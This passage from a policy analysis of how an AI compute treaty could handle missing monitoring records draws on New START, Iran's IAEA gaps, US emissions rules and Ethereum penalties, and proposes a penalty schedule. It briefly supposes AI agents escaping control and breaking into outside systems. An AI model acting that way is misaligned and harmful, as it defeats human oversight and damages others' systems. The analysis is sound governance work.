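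Inspections stopped during the pandemic in March 2020 and never resumed. In August 2022, Russia barred US inspectors from its bases, arguing that Western sanctions and flight bans kept its own inspectors from reaching the United States. The State Department denied this. On February 21, 2023, President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty. He accused the United States of seeking Russia's strategic defeat and of helping Ukraine attack Russian bomber bases. He also said that any return would have to take British and French nuclear weapons into account.

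Russia did not blame a technical failure for the missing data. Its Foreign Ministry said the country would respect the treaty's limits and still announce launches of long-range ballistic missiles, as a separate 1988 agreement requires. The treaty allows a party to withdraw on three months' notice but has no clause on suspension, and the United States called the suspension legally invalid. Both governments accepted that Russia had not sent the data, but they disagreed about whether it was obliged to.

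The United States retaliated in steps. When Russia did not supply the data due at the end of March, the United States withheld its own. In May it published its overall totals, 1,419 deployed warheads on 662 missiles and bombers, and urged Russia to do the same, but Russia did not. From June 1, the United States stopped sending notifications about the status and location of its missiles and launchers. It also withheld flight data from missile tests and revoked the visas of Russian inspectors. The State Department called these steps lawful countermeasures in a fact sheet and said the United States would reverse them if Russia returned to compliance. Like Russia, the United States kept announcing missile launches.

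Both sides could still count missile silos and submarines by satellite, but not the warheads inside each missile, which inspectors used to check in person. Losing those checks mattered because Russia's last declaration, for September 2022, listed 1,549 deployed warheads, one below the limit. In its report on 2024, the State Department was confident that Russia had not gone far above the limit, but said Russia might have exceeded it by a small number for part of the year.

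Neither country ever supplied the missing data. In September 2025, Putin offered to observe the treaty's numerical limits for a year after it expired if the United States did the same, but the offer did not include notifications or inspections. The duty to supply the data ended when the treaty expired on February 5, 2026.

### What silence cost

| Case | Length of the silence | Formal response | Records recovered |
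| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Russian radionuclide stations | About 7 days at Bilibino, at least 9 at Dubna and Kirov | None | Backfill from at least two stations |
| Iran's centrifuge workshops | Since February 2021 | None aimed at the withheld recordings | None |
| Iran's enriched uranium | Since June 2025 | Report to the Security Council after 15 months | None |
| New START data | March 2023 to February 2026 | US withholding, starting within weeks | None |

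In the two cases where a government stopped sending data and faced no formal penalty, it could say that sharing the data was voluntary. The same problem could arise under an AI treaty, because monitoring equipment might well start running before enough countries have ratified. If the treaty leaves reporting voluntary in that period, a party can withhold records of an incident without breaking any rule. The states that have joined could instead make reporting binding on one another from the day the equipment is switched on.

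A binding duty did not ensure a quick response to Iran. The Board did not report Iran's failure until September 2026, and the Security Council may do nothing about it. After a similar report in 2006, the Council ordered Iran to halt some nuclear activities and later imposed a series of sanctions. The procedure was the same both times, but in 2026 two countries with vetoes sided with Iran. A treaty body for AI would face this problem whenever the silent party or one of its allies held a veto.

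Iran has faced other serious consequences. UN sanctions returned in 2025, but because talks on restoring the 2015 deal had failed, not because of a missed report. The military attacks are even harder to count as a penalty for withholding information, since they came before most of the withholding. Until June 2025, IAEA inspectors were at Iranian facilities almost every day. Whatever damage the attacks did to Iran's nuclear program, the monitoring gap that followed is much broader than the one that began in 2021, because it also covers the enriched uranium.

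### What late data could repair

Only the Russian stations supplied their missing data later, so these cases offer little evidence on whether doing so restores trust. The CTBTO was satisfied enough to praise the operators. But the dispute was over an accident that the network was not designed to detect, and less was at stake than in a dispute about a secret bomb test.

The Iranian cases better show when backfill stops being useful. For the first 16 months after February 2021, Iran could have closed most of the gap by handing over the recordings. After it removed the cameras, even a full handover would have left the inspectors with an incomplete history. Since June 2025, the IAEA has needed access to the nuclear material itself to establish a new starting point, and Grossi has proposed returning to normal inspections in gradual steps. An AI treaty should say in advance how a party can re-establish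 trust when its records are permanently lost, perhaps through a count of every chip and a search for undeclared models. Otherwise, a party that has lost its records cannot regain good standing and has less reason to cooperate.

It would also help to settle who keeps the records if inspectors have to leave. Iran held the only copies of its recordings, and the IAEA's observations ended when its inspectors left in 2025. If sealed devices at a data center sent encrypted copies abroad, to be opened only under agreed conditions, the monitored party would not control the copies already sent, even after an evacuation or a dispute. That party would have to trust the encryption and whoever held the keys.

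### Withholding in return

The United States said its countermeasures were meant to bring Russia back into compliance with New START, but Russia had not complied by the time the treaty expired 32 months later. This is weak evidence that the countermeasures were useless, because the dispute was about the war in Ukraine and Russia might have stayed away whatever the United States did. The countermeasures did stop the United States from reporting to a rival that sent nothing back, but they could not replace the knowledge of Russia's warheads that it had lost.

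In the other cases, there was no good way to withhold data in return. CTBTO data go to all member states, and cutting Russia off from them would not have revealed what its filters had collected. The IAEA owes Iran no comparable records.

Under an AI treaty, withholding logs in retaliation would put the least pressure on a state that is hiding a violation. If State A stops sharing its logs to hide a forbidden training run, it probably cares more about finishing the run than about reading State B's logs. If B then stops sharing too, the other members can't monitor either country, and B gains the same chance to cheat. If A later returns to the treaty, it could demand proof that B had complied in the meantime, and B might have none.

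B could avoid much of this harm by continuing to record and to send checkpoints to neutral witnesses, while withholding the records from A. A would lose the benefit of B's openness, but B could still prove afterwards that it hadn't rewritten its log. The two countries should also keep exchanging the few messages that prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, as Russia and the United States did with notices of missile launches. For AI, these might include warnings that a country's agents have escaped control and are attacking foreign systems.

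## Penalties and presumptions for missing records

If one party withholds data and the other does the same in return, both know less. A treaty could instead set a consequence for gaps, such as a deduction from the party's tolerance, an inspection, or an order to switch off its chips. The members would first have to agree on what to presume about missing hours. If a missing hour counts as an hour without forbidden work, a party that plans to break the rules will always do better by leaving gaps than by keeping truthful records.

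### Pessimistic substitutes in US emissions law

The United States has applied a harsher presumption to power plants since the 1990s. Most plants that burn fossil fuels must measure their sulfur dioxide emissions continuously and hold a tradable allowance for every ton. When a monitor fails, the operator must enter a substitute value for each missing hour. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Standard missing data procedures for SO2, NOX, and flow rate* bases that value on the length of the outage and on the monitor's availability, which is the share of the plant's operating hours for which the monitor has valid data.

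| Availability | Shorter outage | Longer outage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 95% or more | Up to 24 hours: average of the hours before and after | Over 24 hours: 90th percentile of the last 720 valid hours, or that average if higher |
| 90% to below 95% | Up to 8 hours: average of the hours before and after | Over 8 hours: 95th percentile of the last 720 valid hours, or that average if higher |
| 80% to below 90% | Highest value in the last 720 valid hours | The same |
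| Below 80% | Highest concentration the plant could produce | The same |

Suppose a monitor read 400 parts per million just before a six-hour outage and 420 just after. Its highest recent reading was 900, and the plant could in theory reach 2,000. If the monitor's availability is 97%, the operator reports 410 for each missing hour. At 85% the figure is 900, and at 75% it is 2,000. Every overstated ton uses up an allowance, so poor maintenance costs the operator money even if the plant's real emissions never changed.

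*Fundamentals of Successful Monitoring, Reporting, and Verification under a Cap-and-Trade Program*, by three EPA officials (Schakenbach, Vollaro and Forte, 2006), explains that the agency chose the bands using historical data on the monitors' reliability. A plant that ends the year with too few allowances also pays an automatic penalty. In 2004 this was $2,963 per ton, while an allowance cost about $300. The owners of four of the program's 3,391 units owed about $1.4 million for 465 tons they could have covered for about $139,500, and they also had to make up the 465 tons the following year.

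Plants rarely lose data under these rules. EPA (2021) found that 99.4% of the data from 2015 to 2019 were measured and the other 0.6% were substitutes. About 42% of the substituted hours fell under the harshest formulas. The Jersey City air monitor delivered data on 88% of its scheduled days under a rule that typically allowed gaps of up to 25%. The instruments and their owners differ, so the penalty may explain only part of the difference in completeness.

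The mildest band still leaves room for cheating, because an operator who burned dirtier coal only during a short outage could report the cleaner average from before and after it.

### Counting a missing hour as prohibited use

That weakness would make averaging useless for computation. A plant's emissions during an outage usually resemble those before and after it, so the average is a fair estimate. But prohibited training would not appear in any of the recorded hours, so the average would be zero for both honest parties and cheats.

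The availability bands are also too wide. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Determination of monitor data availability for standard missing data procedures* calculates availability over the previous 8,760 operating hours, which is a year for a plant that runs continuously. A monitor can miss 438 of those hours and stay in the top band. In that time, a data center with 10,000 H100 chips could complete six training runs that the draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues would prohibit.

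A treaty would therefore have to start with the most pessimistic value and count every missing hour as prohibited work at full capacity:

charged chip-hours = chips × missing hours × share of chips not shown to be off

If the data center with 10,000 chips lost its records for five hours, the charge would be 50,000 chip-hours, or 7% of a prohibited run. The last term in the formula is similar to the emissions rule, which counts only the hours when the plant is running. In the two lowest bands, the Code of Federal Regulations also allows a smaller substitute if the operator can show that the plant's pollution controls worked throughout the outage.

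A power plant must give up allowances it could have sold to cover hours with missing emissions records. A treaty that bans large training runs gives parties no such quota, but it could deduct the charge for missing records from a small tolerance, such as 70,000 unverified chip-hours for the whole party. Requiring the party to idle its chips later, as plants make up for excess emissions the next year, would work less well because any forbidden model trained during the gap would still exist.

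The charge for a missing record is based on the worst case, but it is not an accusation. An honest party whose recorder breaks can avoid the charge by cutting power to the chips, though it loses some working time. However, a party with tolerance left is still better off withholding a record than submitting a truthful one that shows a violation, so the tolerance must be too small to allow anything dangerous.

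### How Ethereum punishes absence and contradiction

The Ethereum blockchain also penalizes missing votes, whatever the cause. Its validators vote on new blocks in rounds of 6.4 minutes, called epochs, and a block becomes final when validators holding two-thirds of all deposits have voted for it. When absences prevent this for more than four epochs, an emergency penalty called the inactivity leak shrinks the absent validators' deposits until the remaining validators again hold two-thirds of the total.

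eth2book's *Inactivity leak*, a chapter of Benjamin Edgington's online guide to Ethereum, gives the formula. In each epoch, an absent validator loses its deposit multiplied by t and divided by 16.8 million, where t is the number of epochs since a block last became final. A validator that is absent throughout loses about 0.15% of its deposit in one day, 0.6% in two days, 7% in a week and 39% in 18 days. Doubling the length of the stall roughly quadruples the loss.

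The same pattern might suit a treaty because long gaps leave inspectors less able to stop a violation. But a penalty that grows this way encourages a party to split one long gap into several short ones. Under this formula, the penalty for seven separate one-day gaps would be about 1%, compared with 7% for a single week-long gap.

Ethereum penalizes repeated absences in proportion to a score it keeps for each validator. During a leak, the score rises by 4 for every missed vote and falls by 1 for every timely one, though never below zero. The designers introduced individual scores to spare people who were trying to stay online. Vitalik Buterin, Ethereum's co-founder, had complained that under the older rule a validator that performed 90% of its duties could lose 4% of its balance in a leak where absent validators lost 40%.

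A validator that votes at least 80% of the time is now barely penalized, which would be far too lenient for an activity log. If each missed hour adds b points to a party's score and each recorded hour subtracts one, the party can be silent for a fraction 1/(b + 1) of the time before its score starts to rise. Adding 999 points for each missed hour would reduce the tolerated silence to 0.1%.

The leak has been tested little in practice. It first started on Ethereum's main network in May 2023, when finality was delayed for nine epochs. Lewis-Pye and colleagues call it a heuristic for holding absent validators responsible. It can also punish validators that are still active. If a broken connection divided the network, each half would count the other as absent and drain its deposits, and Ethereum might permanently split into two chains. Rival blocs of states could similarly declare each other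 in breach, which is another reason to let neutral recipients decide whether a checkpoint arrived.

Validators receive no rewards for these votes during a leak, even if they vote on time. Otherwise an attacker could knock other validators offline and keep earning rewards while they lost money. Likewise, a treaty should not reward a state for reporting a gap in a rival's log, especially if the state could have caused the gap.

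Contradictory signatures lead to a different penalty, called slashing. According to eth2book's *Slashing*, it applies, for example, when a validator signs two blocks for the same position in the chain. Ethereum then removes the validator, whatever the operator's reason. The guide *Proof-of-stake rewards and penalties* puts the immediate loss at 0.0078 ether (Ethereum's currency) from a deposit of 32, and the removal takes 36 days. Halfway through, the validator can lose a further share of its deposit, equal to three times the share of all deposits slashed around the same time. If that share is 10%, each offender loses another 30%, and if it is a third or more, each loses its whole deposit.

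The lighter treatment of isolated cases makes sense because nearly all slashings so far have been accidents. Operators typically ran the same signing key on two machines, perhaps to improve reliability. A data center with a backup signing server could produce conflicting checkpoints in the same way, so proof of who signed them doesn't prove intent to deceive. An isolated contradiction also costs a validator less than a week's absence during a leak, although absence doesn't lead to immediate removal.

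Ethereum used to take 1/32 of the deposit as an immediate penalty. When its developers were considering much larger deposits, mike and barnabé (2023), in *Slashing penalty analysis; EIP-7251*, proposed an initial penalty that was fixed or grew more slowly than the deposit. Ethereum's specification now sets the initial penalty at 1/4,096 of the deposit, so the largest permitted deposit, 2,048 ether, would lose 0.5 ether instead of 64. The states with the most chips would probably ask for similar relief from treaty penalties.

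At launch, Ethereum also set the inactivity leak to a quarter of its present strength, in case early software faults caused a stall. A treaty could also start with mild penalties while inspectors learn how often recorders fail by accident. The tolerance for unverified chip-hours should not be looser in that period, because a forbidden run is as dangerous in the first year as in any later one.

### Inspections without an accuser

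Counting missing hours against a party can limit what it hides, but somebody still has to find out what happened. Six of the eight treaty proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare provide for challenge inspections, which usually begin when one state accuses another. In *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026) examined 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties. They warn that states tend not to request challenge inspections when the suspect has a powerful ally, and propose that anomalies in computing data should trigger inspections automatically.

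Inspectors could visit after every log gap longer than a fixed limit and after one in ten shorter gaps, chosen by a random number that neither side controls. A party with one short gap a week would have a 99.6% chance of at least one inspection within a year. An honest data center with eight short gaps a year would receive 0.8 visits on average.

With 200 data centers, this comes to 160 inspections a year. That seems manageable, since the IAEA carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities. Finding inspectors may be harder. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the salaries of nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000, while senior engineers at leading AI laboratories may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

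Automatic triggers would also move the political argument to before the treaty is signed, when states would haggle over the limits. Powerful states might demand limits that their own data centers would seldom reach. Triggers also would not stop a host from turning inspectors away, as Iran has done.

### Chips that stop without a new license

A chip that needs regular authorization could enforce a penalty even when the host refuses to cooperate. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a design with thousands of small security circuits spread across each chip. Each circuit holds a usage allowance that falls as the chip works. To refill it, the circuit checks the signature on a new license, using a random number to prevent old licenses from being reused. If the allowance reaches zero, the circuit disables the part of the chip it controls. Ten thousand such circuits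 would take up less than 1% of an H100.

If each new license depended on the latest checkpoint, a party that stopped publishing would lose the use of its chips without a vote, an accusation or an inspection.

Another design lets an unlicensed chip keep running at 1% of its normal performance. With 100,000 chips, the slowdown would give inspectors about a month before a prohibited run finished, but it would not prevent the violation by itself.

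Neither option is ready. On-chip metering is a related technology, and Ansari cites an estimate that leading chipmakers would need 18 months to four years to develop it and four more years to deploy it widely. Remote disablement also faces a political objection, because whoever controls the licenses could threaten another country's economy. An intruder who stole the signing key might do the same.

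Requiring several governments to approve each license would reduce the power of any one of them, but it creates a new form of withholding. If State A's chips need State B's signature, B can stop them by doing nothing and then claim that its systems are down. Ansari notes that designers haven't settled what should happen when a required signatory doesn't respond to a request to approve a training run. Letting chips run unless somebody objects wouldn't work either, because a cheating party could disconnect its chips so that no objection reached them.

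A better arrangement would let any three of five neutral witnesses renew a license, and would require the witnesses to approve renewal whenever they receive a valid checkpoint. Chips that run hospitals or power grids would also need a sealed emergency override, with an automatic inspection if anyone breaks the seal.

### What international law provides

Without special rules in the treaty, governments would have to rely on general international law. Its leading case on inference from exclusive control is Corfu Channel, which the International Court of Justice decided in 1949. Two British destroyers had struck mines in Albanian waters in 1946, and more than 40 sailors died. Britain could not show who had laid the mines.

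The Court held that Albania's control of its territory neither proved that it knew about the mines nor shifted the burden of proof. But because such control often puts direct evidence out of a victim's reach, the victim may have "a more liberal recourse to inferences of fact and circumstantial evidence". The inferences must leave no room for reasonable doubt. Albania had watched the channel closely, and lookouts on its coast would have noticed anyone laying mines. The Court concluded that Albania must have known, and held it responsible for failing to warn the ships.

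The same reasoning would help a state that complains about a gap in a data center's records, since the operator controls the building, the recorder and the staff. The standard of proof would still be hard to meet. Even if a recorder reported as burned out turns out to work perfectly, and the data center used full power during the gap, there might still be a substantial chance that the accused party is innocent. If negotiators want missing hours to count against a party, they have to write that into the treaty.

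In the same case, Britain refused to hand over certain naval orders on grounds of secrecy, and the Court declined to draw any conclusion against it from the refusal alone. A state that withheld records of military computing could cite that part of the judgment.

A party whose machine room flooded would probably plead force majeure. Under the UN International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility, this defense requires an irresistible force or an unforeseen event beyond the state's control that makes performance materially impossible. It fails if the state caused the situation or accepted the risk. In the 1990 Rainbow Warrior arbitration, the tribunal rejected France's defense because greater difficulty or burden does not make performance impossible.

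A flood could excuse a missing record, but it would seldom excuse the decision to keep chips running without one. Routine disk failures would rarely qualify as an excuse, because engineers expect them. The duty to publish resumes as soon as publication is possible again. A treaty can accept the excuse and still count the unrecorded chip-hours, because inspectors still don't know what the chips were doing.

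Other members may also claim a material breach, which the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties defines as a repudiation of the treaty or a violation of a provision essential to its object or purpose. One late checkpoint would hardly qualify, but months of refusal probably would. The remedy is to suspend or end the treaty in whole or in part, which may be what the party withholding records wants. A state must normally give three months' notice before acting, unless the matter is especially urgent. The United States has never ratified the convention, but it accepts many of its rules as customary law.

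Countermeasures allow an injured state to suspend some of its obligations to the offending state. They must aim to restore compliance, be proportionate to the injury, be reversible as far as possible, and not involve force. The injured state must normally first demand compliance and offer to negotiate, and if it has misjudged the facts, its response is a breach. These limits suit long disputes better than disputes over a training run that takes hours. More specific treaty rules override both the convention and the Commission's articles, so the parties can agree on faster procedures.

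### Fixed consequences or case-by-case judgment

The most practical argument for fixed consequences is that nobody has to accuse a government. The response to a missing checkpoint is the same whether the government responsible is an ally, a rival or a great power. Because the consequences are known in advance, engineers can also judge how much a second recorder or a backup connection is worth.

Schakenbach and colleagues credit the emissions program's automatic rules with reducing the need for enforcement. They report only nine monitoring-related enforcement cases in ten years, and say that penalties written into law usefully remove some of the agency's discretion. However, the program also had electronic checks, field audits and an agency that answered companies' questions, and US courts could make a company pay, so the automatic penalties were not the only reason for the low number of cases.

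A fixed rule can be unfair because an earthquake and a deliberate shutdown may produce gaps of the same length, and only judgment can distinguish them. Chrome used such judgment when it declined to disqualify Aviator after one missed deadline. A cheat can also plan gaps that stay within a published tolerance.

European emissions rules leave more to the authorities. An operator with missing data must estimate "conservative surrogate data" by a suitable method, according to AWAC (2022), the air and climate agency of Wallonia, Belgium. If the operator has no written method, it must write one and submit it for approval. This can suit unusual equipment better than four fixed bands, but it would be risky between rival states, which would argue over each new method while the gap continued.

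Even when gaps are judged case by case, a cheat can sometimes know how much it can leave unrecorded without penalty. Under the vetoes in the draft by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, the United States or China could safely assume that a gap in its own records would have no consequences. Discretion may therefore allow the parties with the most chips to do more unrecorded work than a fixed tolerance would.

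Members could keep both by making consequences take effect automatically and using judgment only to lift them. The World Trade Organization adopted a similar default in 1995, when it made panel rulings binding unless every member agreed to reject them. But the United States blocked the appointment of appeal judges until, in 2019, the appeals body could no longer function. A losing state could then stall a ruling by appealing it. To avoid the same problem, an AI treaty would need a way to fill empty seats on its panels without the consent of every party.

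Fixed rules seem best for deciding what is late, how many chip-hours to count for missing records and when inspectors should visit, because those decisions depend on quantities and times. Severe penalties for deception require a finding about intent, so a panel should hear the evidence first.

### An illustrative schedule

The illustrative schedule below assumes a party with one data center of 10,000 H100s, under a ban on training runs above 10^24 FLOP. A run of 10^24 FLOP would take 69 hours there.

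| Element | Illustrative rule |
| --- | --- |
| Deadline | Each hour's records, and a checkpoint covering them, reach three of five recipients within 1 hour |
| Notice | The party reports a failure within 1 hour of the missed deadline and announces maintenance 7 days ahead |
| Tolerance for late records | 32 hours per gap and 60 hours a year, provided an outsider confirms within 6 hours that a sealed recorder is working and still holds the records |
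| Tolerance for missing records | 70,000 chip-hours in total, with no annual reset |
| Inspection | Within 24 hours after any gap longer than 6 hours, any refusal of records, or the eighth gap in 90 days; after one in ten other gaps, chosen by lot |
| Power-off | After the party has used up a tolerance, it must switch off any chips whose records are missing or late |
| Penalty | No new large training runs for 90 days if the party disobeys a power-off or blocks an inspection |
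| Appeal | A panel can cancel a charge or penalty on the evidence, but the consequence stands until it does |

The 32-hour limit is the longest publication gap that would still leave inspectors time to stop a run at a data center of this size. The schedule treats late records as missing until an outsider has checked the recorder. The 10,000 chips use up 60,000 chip-hours of the tolerance in six hours, so the check has to happen before the seventh hour ends. A panel would deal separately with forged records and conflicting checkpoints.

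Larger data centers would need different numbers. One with 100,000 chips would be allowed a gap of only 42 minutes in its records, which is too short for a visit, so the sealed recorder would need its own satellite link to send checkpoints when the main connection failed. The 90-day penalty is the least certain entry, because no calculation supports that length and the other members might have trouble enforcing it.

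### Five test cases

| Case | Chip-hours charged at first | Charge that remains | Consequence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30-hour cable cut, full backfill | Up to 60,000 | 0 | Inspection |
| 40 minutes of silence every week | 6,667 a week | 6,667 a week | Inspection by the eighth gap, power-off during the eleventh |
| Checkpoints on time, records of a 500-chip job refused | 12,000 a day | The same, until inspectors see the records | Inspection, and power-off for those chips on the sixth day |
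| One record lost for good | 8 | 8 | One-in-ten chance of an inspection |
| Announced maintenance, chips shown to be off | 0 | 0 | None |

In the first case, a resident inspector checks the sealed recorder five hours after the cable breaks, and from then on the gap counts as late publication. When the connection returns, the party delivers all the missing records, their hashes fit the chain, and the charge is dropped. Publication, review and response would have taken 67 of the 69 hours needed for a prohibited run, leaving a margin of only two hours. The party has also used half of its yearly tolerance for late records. If nobody had been able to check the recorder, the party would have had to switch off its chips after seven hours, even though the backfill later cleared it. An honest party can avoid that shutdown by paying for a backup link.

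Neither existing system would penalize the weekly 40-minute gap. Availability would be 99.6%, well inside the top band for power plants, and Ethereum's score would stay near zero. At this data center, the missing time would add up to a prohibited run in about two years. Under the schedule, the eighth gap always triggers an inspection, and there is a 52% chance that the lottery triggers one earlier. Ten gaps use up 66,667 chip-hours, so the party must switch off the chips 20 minutes into the eleventh. If the gaps come from an innocent weekly restart of the recorder, the party can switch off the chips during each restart and lose only 0.4% of its working time.

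In the third case, suppose the refused job is military and a disclosed field in each record shows that it ran on 500 chips. Inspectors can count those chips and compare power readings without learning what the job does, and the charge covers only that part of the data center. The party can stop the charge by showing inspectors the records in a secure room. Without the disclosed field, inspectors would have to charge all 10,000 chips, and the tolerance would run out in seven hours. A government with real military secrets therefore has a good reason to disclose the size of each job.

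In the table, the lost record is an hourly entry from a recorder that covers eight chips. The hash chain shows that exactly one entry is missing and prevents the party from writing a replacement. The missing eight chip-hours are about 0.01% of the tolerance, so the loss deserves no penalty. Counting only chip-hours would be misleading if the lost record described an AI agent's actions, because it might be the only record of the agent breaking into an outside system. A treaty that covers agents would need a separate rule, such as an inspection after every lost agent record.

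Announced maintenance doesn't count against the party if it cuts the power, lets inspectors seal the switches, and has a separate meter confirm the shutdown. If the party left the chips idling for 12 hours, inspectors could be unable to rule out the use of up to 26% of their capacity, based on the A100 measurements of Kimpson and colleagues. That would be 31,200 chip-hours, almost half the tolerance. Even with the chips off, someone could alter the recorder while it is open for repair, so inspectors would have to test and reseal it before the party turned the chips back on.
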